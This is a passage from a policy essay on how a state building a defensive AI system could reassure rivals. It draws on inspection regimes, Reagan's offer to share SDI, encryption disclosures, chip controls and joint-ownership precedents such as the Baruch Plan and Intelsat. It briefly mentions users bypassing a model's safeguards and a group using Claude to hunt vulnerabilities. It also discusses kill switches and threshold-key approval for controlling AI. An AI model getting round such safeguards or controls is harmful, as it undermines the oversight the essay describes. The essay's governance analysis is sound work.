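| **Deployed model** | Comparing the hashes of stored files | Proof that the chips ran that file and nothing else |

The monitoring equipment will take time to put in place even after governments agree to use it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. Precise monitoring might require a device for every chip, and analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million of a single model, the H100, in 2024. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but would make violations easier to hide.

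The builder could therefore invite people in first and add instruments as they become available. Early visits would do little to calm a rival that already feared imminent domination. But they would show where the data centres are, which later inspectors will need to know, and let both sides practise handling disputes while less is at stake.

### Who should inspect

The rival's own officials would have the strongest motive to find a violation, and their government would be most likely to believe them. But for the same reasons, they are also the inspectors most likely to be spies. The INF Treaty handled this risk with escorts and fixed procedures. An escort can keep an inspector out of restricted rooms, but may not notice a tiny device left in a room the inspector is allowed to enter.

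A neutral state has less reason to steal the model, but it may not have enough experts to understand it. It may also depend on the builder for chips, trade or military protection. Since the system is meant to protect many countries, some apparently neutral states may rely on it for their own defence and be reluctant to report a problem.

An international agency can draw staff from many countries and apply one set of rules to everyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency is the usual model. However, an agency takes years to build and has no intelligence service of its own. Coe and Vaynman add that a state may fear that the agency will hide evidence of cheating, or that an adversary will plant spies in it. The CIA, for example, infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

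Scientists can sometimes start sooner, as they did with the seismometers and on the Slava. They share technical standards and can try out a method without committing their governments. But they cannot demand access, and the Soviet military could make them switch off their instruments whenever it liked. Many leading AI researchers work for the companies they would be inspecting, or hope to.

Baker and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that a national verification office employ citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. This division of labour could be extended by letting the rival choose which chips, records and hours to examine, so that the builder could not steer the sample. Neutral technicians could handle the sensitive material in a sealed facility, and both governments could receive the result at the same moment. The rival would then have to trust the technicians to report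 honestly, but would not have to rely on them to choose what to examine.

Private auditors are closest to starting work. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

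Officials in Beijing would have good reasons to discount a favourable audit. The companies hire and pay the auditors under a voluntary accord with the American government, whose intentions China doubts. American law might prevent auditors from disclosing a secret military project if they found one. A company can also have excellent internal controls while an intelligence agency uses its model to attack someone, because controls on the company do not bind the agency.

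The audits could still become useful to a rival if the builder let a foreign expert nominated by the rival check them. The expert could choose one completed test at random and watch a neutral team repeat it in a sealed facility. A match would show only that one result was sound, but an auditor who knew that any test might be repeated would have more reason to report all of them honestly.

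## Sharing access to the defence

Even if inspectors confirm that a stabilization system is purely defensive, it still leaves rivals exposed to attacks that its builder no longer has to fear. The builder could correct this imbalance by sharing the protection. In the 1980s, President Ronald Reagan offered to share a planned missile defence with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him.

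### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 Reagan called for research into a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Yonas, its first chief scientist, recalls helping to prepare a five-year, $25 billion research plan that summer. The planners considered particle beams and lasers in orbit or on the ground, and found that all needed many scientific advances. The physicist Edward Teller promoted an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which Reagan's science adviser later called "a pack of lies". By 1986, Yonas writes, the programme had few if any technical accomplishments.

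The Soviet Union feared that a shield would make an American first strike possible, the danger that the ABM Treaty was meant to prevent. Even an imperfect shield could do this. A shield that stops 95% of warheads would let 500 through in an attack with 10,000, more than enough to destroy a country. But if its owner struck first and destroyed 90% of the enemy's warheads, only 1,000 would be left to retaliate and 50 would get through. In *What Really Happened at Reykjavik*, Shultz notes that the side without a shield might also be tempted to use its weapons before they became obsolete.

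Gorbachev received conflicting advice about how close the danger was. According to Yonas, military advisers told him that the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in space-based missile defence, and Soviet negotiators expected American weapons in space by 1990. Blanton and Savranskaya, in *Reykjavik*, report that Soviet scientists thought SDI would probably not work, and that decoys and extra launchers would defeat it cheaply. In March 1986 Gorbachev told his colleagues it was "time to stop being scared" of it. Soviet weapons builders had reason to take SDI seriously because it helped them ask for money. They were preparing an experimental space laser, which failed to reach orbit in 1987.

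### The offer at Reykjavik

Reagan had offered to share the technology when he first met Gorbachev, at Geneva in November 1985. He made the offer more formal in a letter in July 1986. A side that wanted to deploy a shield would have to present a plan for "sharing the benefits of strategic defense" and for eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of talks produced no agreement, either side could deploy alone after giving six months' notice.

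The two leaders met again at Reykjavik, in Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records the terms that Reagan described in the first session:

1. Both sides would continue their research within the limits of the ABM Treaty.
2. A side that wanted to test beyond those limits would invite the other's representatives to watch.
3. If the tests showed that an American system was practical, the United States would have to share it.
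4. The two sides would have two years to negotiate the sharing and the elimination of ballistic missiles.

Reagan wanted to sign a treaty immediately so that it would bind later presidents. He also argued that a first strike would be impossible, because the missiles would be gone before the shield was in place.

Gorbachev answered that afternoon that he could not take the promise to share seriously, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He said the United States would not give the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, so handing over its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought others would not receive the benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

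According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the next morning's session, Reagan tried a different argument, that the United States would share out of self-interest because technology that everyone had would threaten nobody. Gorbachev returned to the ABM Treaty, saying he could not dismantle missiles while the other side was free to build a defence against those that remained.

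By the last session, Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed in principle to eliminate all nuclear weapons within ten years and not to leave the ABM Treaty during that time. But Gorbachev wanted the text to confine tests of space-based defences to laboratories. Reagan would promise only to keep to the research, development and testing that the treaty permitted, and the two governments disagreed about what it permitted. The US State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986) records Reagan promising again to make the defence available, but this did not settle the dispute.

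The Soviet record, *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (National Security Archive, 1986), gives a similar account of the ending. Gorbachev said that people in Moscow would call him "a fool and irresponsible leader" if he let the United States test in space while both sides disarmed. He offered to sign within two minutes if Reagan gave up those tests. Reagan said he had promised Americans not to give up SDI, and asked Gorbachev to allow the tests as a personal favour. Gorbachev refused, and they left without an agreement.

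Gorbachev soon softened his position. On 30 October he told the Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee, that he would accept tests in the air and at ground sites, but not in space. Blanton and Savranskaya report that American officials declined to discuss this when the foreign ministers met in Vienna a week later.

The Soviet Union was still refusing to sign a separate treaty on intermediate-range (INF) missiles unless the United States accepted limits on SDI. In February 1987 Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, argued publicly that the Soviet Union should drop this condition because an opponent could always overcome such a shield. On 28 February Gorbachev announced that he would settle the INF question separately, and he and Reagan signed the treaty that December. Gorbachev had strong reasons of his own to settle, since he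 regarded the American Pershing II missiles in Europe as a gun at the Soviet Union's temple. The offer to share SDI seems to have contributed very little to the agreement. The United States never deployed the shield, so nobody learned whether it would have kept its promise to share it.

### Why the offer failed

Reagan probably meant his offer to share SDI. In February 1986 he reminded his own officials of the principle of sharing it once it was ready to deploy, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). He had no Soviet audience to impress at that meeting. But Blanton and Savranskaya write that no member of his cabinet believed the United States could or would share it. Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser, thought that military and intelligence officials would never accept open laboratories.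 Reagan was due to leave office in January 1989, so his successors would have had to carry out the promise.

Gorbachev's later behaviour suggests that sincerity would not have been enough. Blanton and Savranskaya think he realised after the summit that Reagan was perhaps sincere even about sharing. But he kept objecting to tests in space.

The long delay was a more serious weakness. According to a U.S. State Department history, White House staff described SDI that week as research that would show by the early 1990s whether effective defences were feasible. The Soviet Union would have had to begin dismantling missiles and tolerate American tests long before it received anything. The power-shift problem also applied, because by the time the United States had a shield to share, the Soviet Union would have had fewer missiles with which to punish a broken promise. Reagan offered a binding treaty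 in response, but he proposed that it supersede parts of the ABM Treaty, which was itself meant to last indefinitely.

Gorbachev could immediately check the American offer to share SDI against existing export controls. The United States and its allies restricted sales of militarily useful technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. They feared that the Soviet Union would become stronger, and that fear was also a reason to withhold SDI, even if an American official could have replied that the controls would end once relations improved.

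The delay and the ease of backing out probably did more damage than the export controls. If Washington had sold the Soviet Union all the drilling equipment it wanted, Gorbachev would have had better evidence of goodwill but no protection if a later president changed course. Sharing might not have made both countries safe even if the United States had kept its promise. Identical shields would help whichever side struck first, and each side would know the weaknesses of the other's. Reagan addressed this problem better with his proposal to eliminate the missiles first than with his promise to share.

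### Four things a builder could share

Reagan sometimes spoke of sharing the "benefits" of SDI and sometimes of sharing the technology. A builder of defensive AI should be more precise about what it offers to share, because sharing protection, use of the system, the technology itself or the economic gains would have very different consequences.

| What the builder shares | What the rival gains | Can the builder withdraw it? | Does it help the rival attack? |
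|---|---|---|---|
| **Protection**, such as software patches, encryption standards and warnings about rogue agents | Fewer ways into its networks | It cannot take back what it has published, but it can stop sending warnings | Slightly, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes |
| **Use of the system**, through a remote connection | The ability to search its own software for flaws | Yes, within minutes | Yes, unless the builder can detect and block misuse |
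| **The technology**, meaning model weights and training methods | A defence that it controls | No | Yes, with almost no limit |
| **Economic gains**, such as income, medicines and cheap computing | A larger stake in keeping the peace | It can stop future payments but not recover past ones | Indirectly, because money and computers have military uses |

Sharing protection has an advantage over the other three measures because the builder can no longer exploit any flaw that it helps a rival repair. An aggressive builder therefore gives up attacks that a restrained builder never wanted to make, and this difference is what makes a signal work in Kydd's model. But a builder that found 10,000 flaws could still publish 9,900 of them and keep the 100 most useful for attack secret.

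Protection also reduces what the rival could lose, as a hard limit does. If protection cut the possible loss in the earlier example from 100 to 60, the level of suspicion at which the rival would attack would rise from 20% to 33%.

Economic gains instead give the rival more to lose from a war. Let *E* be the value of the gains the rival keeps only if there is peace and the builder is restrained. The rival then has reason to attack when its suspicion exceeds (*C* + *E*)/(*L* + *E*). If *E* is 15, the threshold rises from 20% to 35/115, or about 30%. The builder would have to convince the rival that the payments would continue, and a large payment might also help the rival arm.

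The builder could easily offer remote use of the system, but a rival would find it hard to accept. A Chinese grid operator that used an American model to find flaws in its control software would have to send that software to American computers. The builder could record every flaw the model found and cut off access during a crisis. Giving the rival the technology itself would solve both problems, but it would also give the rival the builder's means of attack.

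### Encryption as seen from Beijing

In encryption, governments already share protection with their rivals. In August 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published its first post-quantum encryption standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Anyone can read them, check them for mistakes and use them in software. The United States cannot withdraw them from a Chinese bank that has adopted them, and they do not help the bank attack anyone.

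Chinese officials may still hesitate, because many people suspect that the US National Security Agency (NSA) planted weaknesses in earlier standards. In 2025 a Chinese standards institute began inviting proposals for new algorithms of its own. But NIST published its methods, so Chinese mathematicians can test them without relying on American assurances.

The weaknesses that two American companies announced in December 2026 look much less reassuring. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said that the weaknesses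 posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

The American government had already issued a warning on 2 December. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA and two other federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But in a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that the United States had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency.

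An official in Beijing could take the public warning as some evidence of restraint, because a government that wanted to read Chinese messages for as long as possible would have said nothing. But an aggressive government might also issue the warning to protect its own banks. Suppose a restrained government would do so 90% of the time and an aggressive one 45% of the time. A rival that began with a 50% suspicion of aggression would lower it to 33%, which is still above the original 20% threshold for attacking.

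Beijing can learn almost nothing about American intentions from the secrecy about methods, since restrained and aggressive governments would both keep a dangerous technique away from criminals. The secrecy also leaves China exposed, because its engineers do not know which algorithms to replace first, while the NSA and perhaps some allies do. Replacing encryption across a large country takes years. Even a complete replacement would not protect messages that a foreign agency had already recorded and might now be able to decrypt.

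A case from the 1970s shows how long such suspicion can last. The NSA advised IBM on the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for American government and business use, and would not explain part of the design. Outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990, two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful code-breaking technique and found that the unexplained part resisted it unusually well. An IBM designer confirmed in 1994 that his team had known of the technique and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. But the agency had also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break. For well over a decade, outsiders could not tell which of the agency's changes had made the cipher more secure.

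A builder could do better by telling all major governments at the same time which algorithms to replace, without revealing how to attack them. Naming the algorithms would give criminals and hostile agencies a hint about where to look, so the builder might first give governments a short private period to protect the most important systems. A rival that received the private notice would have much better evidence of defensive intent than one that read about it in the press.

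### Early access for defenders

Some AI companies already let defenders use powerful models before the public can. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing to help organisations use a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Anthropic named 11 launch partners besides itself, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. By June, the partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants, each of which had to meet security requirements.

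None of the named launch partners was Chinese. China still benefits when a partner repairs software used worldwide, such as the Linux operating system. But a Chinese company that makes industrial controllers for the domestic market gains little, because no partner has much reason to repair its code. An American intelligence agency with access to a similar model could have a strong reason to examine that code.

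American policy soon showed how easily a builder can withdraw access to a model. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". The company believed the order was issued because of a discovery that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them.

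The government may have had a good reason to act quickly. But the order covered citizens of allied as well as rival countries, so any government that planned to rely on an American model for its defence had reason to reconsider. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that Chinese developers could now advertise their models as more reliable as well as cheaper. Users can download an open-weight model and keep running it even if its developer or a government later decides to restrict access.

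By August, officials in Beijing were worried about the cyber capabilities of the American models, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes a private fear of one closed model that China could not use. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit flaws. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

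Chen also criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and described AI as an international public good. The remarks were partly an advertisement for China's open models, and Chen did not discuss Chinese hacking, but they fit the security dilemma. American companies presented early access as a way to protect the world's software, while Chen, as head of Chinese intelligence, saw a foreign capability that could threaten Chinese infrastructure.

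### The case against sharing

Sharing the technology with a rival could help the rival attack. A model that finds flaws in the software of a Chinese power station can also find them in that of an American one, particularly if both use the same equipment. Even remote access carries this risk. Martin describes an Anthropic report on a Chinese-speaking group, including two people the company identified as undergraduates, that used Claude to search for vulnerabilities. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

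Chinese law adds to the problem. Since September 2021, companies in China have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. An American builder that privately warned a Chinese company about a flaw could expect the Chinese government to learn of it soon afterwards, perhaps before the product's foreign users had installed a fix.

The second danger is theft. A builder that lets a foreign team run its model on foreign machines has more people and buildings to secure. If anyone copied the weights even once, the builder would have shared the technology itself instead of only its use, and could not reverse that.

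Sharing also gives up leverage, because a builder could instead offer access in return for inspections or limits. James Schlesinger, a former American defence secretary, thought SDI was most useful as a bargaining chip. According to Yonas, Shultz advised Reagan before Reykjavik to "give them the sleeves from our vest" and let the Soviet side think it had won the overcoat. But Reagan refused to trade SDI, so its value as a bargaining chip was never fully realised. A builder that keeps access for bargaining should decide in advance what it would accept in exchange.

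Sharing defences also makes a rival harder to spy on, because the rival gains better encryption and has fewer software flaws. Spying helps a builder discover secret weapons programmes or rogue agents, so its security agency may resist sharing protection even when its government has no wish to attack. The agency's resistance would look much the same to the rival as preparation for an attack.

### Delayed release and copies the recipient holds

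Delay in sharing a model reduces the danger of misuse. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details. A builder could likewise use a model to repair widely used software first, then give it to rivals on a fixed date.

Suppose the model finds 10,000 serious flaws in the builder's own networks, and engineers halve the number every two months. After six months, 1,250 remain. A rival that received the model then would have far fewer targets, although the remaining flaws would probably be in power plants and factories, where repairs are difficult. The rival would have been exposed for those six months, but that is much shorter than the wait Reagan offered, and the rival could see whether the first delivery arrived before it relied on a second.

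The builder could make the delivery harder to cancel by sending an encrypted copy of the model at the start. Three neutral countries might each hold part of the key, with any two able to unlock the copy on the agreed date. A later government could not then block access by refusing to send the model, but it could pressure the key holders. The rival would want proof beforehand that the encrypted file contained a working model.

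A safer version would keep the model inside a sealed machine in the rival's country. The rival would control the building and the electricity, and could disconnect the machine from outside networks, so the builder could not shut the model down remotely or read the software that the rival examined. Inspectors could check that the model had no hidden instructions, using the methods already proposed for sealed testing. A determined state might eventually open the machine and steal the weights, so the builder should put in only a model whose theft it could survive.

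The machine could also discourage the rival from hoarding flaws by storing a report of each one it found and sending it automatically to the software's maker after, say, 14 days. The rival would have time to protect its own systems, but the flaw would soon lose its value as a weapon. This would need some outgoing connection, perhaps a storage device that neutral technicians emptied every week. The rival could still write down the flaw and attack within the 14 days, so the design limits stockpiling better than it prevents a sudden attack.

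### Chip restrictions as a contradictory signal

A Chinese official could answer an American offer to share AI defences much as Gorbachev answered Reagan. The United States restricts sales to China of the advanced chips these defences need. Since 19 November 2026 it has also required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule closes a route by which Chinese developers had used American chips without importing them.

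*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay that September calling for continued restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment to preserve the American lead. In the same essay, he said that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance. Beijing would probably have objected to the controls anyway, since it wants the chips.

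The two policies do not always conflict. A builder can publish patches and encryption standards while refusing to sell chips, because these protect the rival without helping it train a stronger model. Reagan's position was harder to defend, since he offered the most advanced technology while withholding ordinary machinery. An American government would face a similar problem if it promised China a copy of its defensive model but withheld the chips needed to run it. A promise to let China use the model remotely would be equally hard to believe while the government was restricting China's remote use of chips.

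Chip controls also make a rival more dependent on the builder's goodwill. If China cannot train a comparable defence, it must either remain exposed or rely on a service that Washington can withdraw. Removing the controls entirely would reduce this dependence, but it would help China compete for a decisive strategic advantage. That could shorten the builder's lead and increase the danger of a race that neither side can control.

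A limited exception would be less risky. The United States could license a fixed number of chips for sealed machines that search the software of Chinese hospitals and power grids for flaws. Inspectors could count the chips and check that they had not moved. As an illustration, if one chip could examine 20 large programs a day, 1,000 chips could examine 20,000. That might greatly improve civilian defence while adding little to China's ability to train frontier models. The machines could still reveal flaws that Chinese agencies might exploit. But China would receive something it could use immediately, and the United States would learn how China treated the arrangement before offering anything more dangerous.

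## Multinational ownership and control

Sharing a defensive system protects the countries that receive it, but the builder can still turn its own copy against one of them. Joint control is meant to prevent that. If several states own the system together, or each holds part of a key needed to operate it, the builder cannot use it without their consent. Joint control would also bind the builder's later governments, as long as they could not take the system back.

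How much multinational control reassures a rival depends on whose consent the builder needs. A veto held by the builder's close allies protects those allies, but a rival may expect them to approve whatever the builder wants. A joint project among allies may even alarm the rival more than a solo project would, because the allies contribute money, chips and engineers. If their contributions doubled the builder's chance of dominance, the allies would have to stop an aggressive builder half the time for the rival to be no worse off than if the builder had worked alone.

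### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed joint control of the atomic bomb less than a year after first using it. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech in which Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could endanger world security, and license the rest. Inspection would be simpler because only the Authority could lawfully do dangerous work, so inspectors who found anyone else doing it would not need to establish its purpose.

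Baruch was adapting the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American government study that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had largely drafted. The report proposed spreading the Authority's plants among many countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, others would soon seize theirs. Baruch kept this idea and warned that a country could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, whereas starting from nothing might take several years.

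The order of the steps made the plan hard for Moscow to accept. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the controls, including punishments for violators, were working. Baruch argued that a country giving up a winning weapon needed "more than words to reassure it". But the Soviet Union would have had to open its uranium deposits to surveyors and give up its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. If Washington had then changed its mind, Moscow would have lost its best chance of catching up.

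Baruch also wanted to prevent any state from vetoing the punishment of a violator. In the UN Security Council, the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself, and most other members were friendlier to Washington. Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* reports that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, told the Council in 1947 that his country could not count on the goodwill of the majority in the control body. He had evidence for this, because on 30 December 1946 the commission had approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

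Five days after Baruch's speech, Gromyko proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks before agreeing on a control system. The United States was rapidly withdrawing its troops from Europe and refused to give up the bomb on those terms, according to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. The Soviet Union later offered to start the ban and the controls at the same time, according to an official report in the National Library of New Zealand, but the two sides still disagreed about how much power the control body should have.

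A better sequence might not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and that Gromyko was certain decades later that Stalin would never have given it up. Washington also could not easily have handed over a few bombs early as a gesture. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, put the American stockpile at around seven bombs at the end of 1946. The number was so secret that military planners had drawn up a war plan requiring 196. Giving up two would have been a large sacrifice and might have revealed how few were left.

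### Four bodies that governments did create

Governments later accepted joint control of other strategic technologies, though usually with narrower powers or a friendlier membership.

| Body | Members | Voting | Who held the equipment | Whom it reassured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **European Coal and Steel Community**, 1952 | France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg | An executive of nine, deciding by majority | National companies | Recent enemies, once both had joined |
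| **International Atomic Energy Agency**, 1957 | Open to nearly all states, including both superpowers | A board, by majority or two-thirds, with no veto | Member states | Rivals, about the spread of bombs to other countries |
| **Urenco**, 1970 | Britain, the Netherlands, West Germany | Unanimity among the three governments on sensitive matters | A shared company, with plants in member countries | Mainly partners |
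| **Intelsat**, 1964 | The United States and its partners at first | Weighted by use, with extra support for major decisions | An American company ran the satellites, and members ran ground stations | Partners |

The Coal and Steel Community is the most encouraging precedent. In May 1950 French foreign minister Robert Schuman proposed placing French and German coal and steel under a common authority, to make war between the two countries "materially impossible". No more than two of the authority's nine members could come from one country. They could fine companies and, with the consent of national ministers, limit production in a crisis. France gained a say over the industries that had armed Germany, and West Germany escaped the one-sided controls the victors had imposed on it.

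However, West Germany was a defeated country with foreign troops on its soil, and a builder with the world's strongest AI would be under much less pressure to accept common rules. France could risk experimenting because American forces protected it. The Soviet Union, which stayed outside, denounced the scheme as a way to rearm West Germany.

Narrowing the planned role of the International Atomic Energy Agency brought both superpowers into it. In December 1953 President Eisenhower suggested that governments deposit uranium in an international bank run by the agency. The agency that opened in 1957 instead mainly inspected equipment that states kept for themselves. Moscow at first resisted strong inspections, but changed its position in the 1960s, when both superpowers increasingly feared that countries such as West Germany would acquire the bomb.

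A common fear of rogue AI could bring rivals into a joint body even if they did not trust each other, just as the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the agency never controlled the superpowers' arsenals, so it did little to calm their fears of each other. When its board finds that a state has broken the rules, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

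Urenco enriches uranium with centrifuges, which can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. A 1970 treaty between Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany requires their governments to agree unanimously on sensitive matters such as transfers of the technology. The company has since supplied centrifuges to a French plant as "black boxes", meaning the operator can use them but not learn how they work. Shared control made it easier for West Germany's partners to accept its enrichment of uranium. West Germany's acceptance of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections probably mattered more to Moscow.

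Intelsat set up the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its voting rules. Votes depended on use of the system. The United States started with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5% as new members joined. For 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members holding another 12.5%. If they had not agreed within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for some matters, including budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so European members could delay a launch but not block it permanently.

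Most decisions were in fact unanimous, and from 1973 a new agreement capped the American share at 40% and began to transfer management from the American company Comsat to Intelsat itself. America's partners therefore gained influence over a technology that the United States could have built alone. But one of the main American aims was a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat is good evidence that a powerful state will share control with its friends, but it provides very little evidence about whether such a state will share control with its enemies.

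### Recent proposals for AI

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has used this history to develop a detailed plan. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

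The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the project's rules, and new members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

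The requirement for founders' agreement is essential, but the draft treaty at the end of the plan omits it. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the entire 23% and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make even major decisions alone. With the founders' requirement, it would need the agreement of at least five of the other eight founders.

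The founders would also share physical control. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. These rules are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has built AGI.

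China could join, but not as a founder, so it would have neither a kill switch nor part of the weights. To stay decisively ahead of competitors, the project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive cheap access and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose AI-related trade. Forethought recognises that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. Officials in Beijing could reasonably see the project as a bid by its nine sponsors for a decisive strategic advantage.

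A joint laboratory could also give its members copies of the models it trains. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies, with a computing cluster secure enough to resist espionage by states. The partnership might transfer the trained weights to a licensed company or public agency in each participating country. Members would depend less on the United States. But unless the hardware enforced joint approval, a government with its own copy could use it without the others' permission, so members would again be sharing access rather than control.

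A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would give China an equal say with the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an executive council that initially consists of the two countries. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. Any training run of more than 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

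The treaty would halt most frontier AI development instead of creating a joint project. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, so any sizeable stabilization system would probably need an exemption, which the technical body can grant and either country can veto. China could therefore veto the system before it existed, when a veto would be most useful. Washington would have to accept that China could stop the US defensive programme altogether. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

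States could also keep separate AI projects but share control of the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could hold a licence without which the other bloc's chips would stop working. They expect states to use this power mainly as leverage, for example to persuade a leader to slow down or share its technology. They also consider chips that enforce common rules. Every major state would have to sign any change to the rules, and each version would expire after perhaps three months so that nobody could run old rules indefinitely. A majority could extend the existing rules, so one state could not shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

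### Approval from three of five states

Suppose a stabilization system can defend its owners' networks freely but needs approval from three of five states to act anywhere else. Each state holds a fragment of a cryptographic signing key, and it takes any three fragments to produce a valid signature. Each order names the target network, the permitted action and an expiry time. A processor beside the system's chips rejects any order without a valid signature.

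| Who holds the five fragments | What the builder needs to attack the rival | What happens in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Builder and four allies | Any two allies | The allies can act quickly |
| Builder, three allies and the rival | Any two allies | The rival is outvoted but sees every request |
| Builder, one ally, a neutral state, the rival and its ally | Its ally and the neutral state | The neutral state may decide alone |
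| Any five, with a rule that the target state must also sign | The rival's own signature | The rival can refuse help on its own territory |

The first arrangement reassures a rival only if it expects the allies to refuse. Suppose each of the four allies would independently approve an attack with a probability of 10%. An aggressive builder would then get the two approvals it needs only about 5% of the time. In the earlier example, the rival loses 20 units by attacking and 100 by being exploited. Even if it were certain that the builder was aggressive, it would expect to lose only about 5 units by waiting, so it would not attack.

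But officials in Beijing might assume that countries under American military protection would find it hard to refuse. If they put each ally's chance of approving at 50%, the builder would win approval 69% of the time, and the rival would attack once its suspicion passed 29%. Replacing one ally with the rival cuts the chance of approval to 50% and raises the suspicion threshold to 40%. The rival would also see the request, which would give it some warning. It still could not block an attack alone, since that takes three refusals, so it would be in much the same position as Gromyko.

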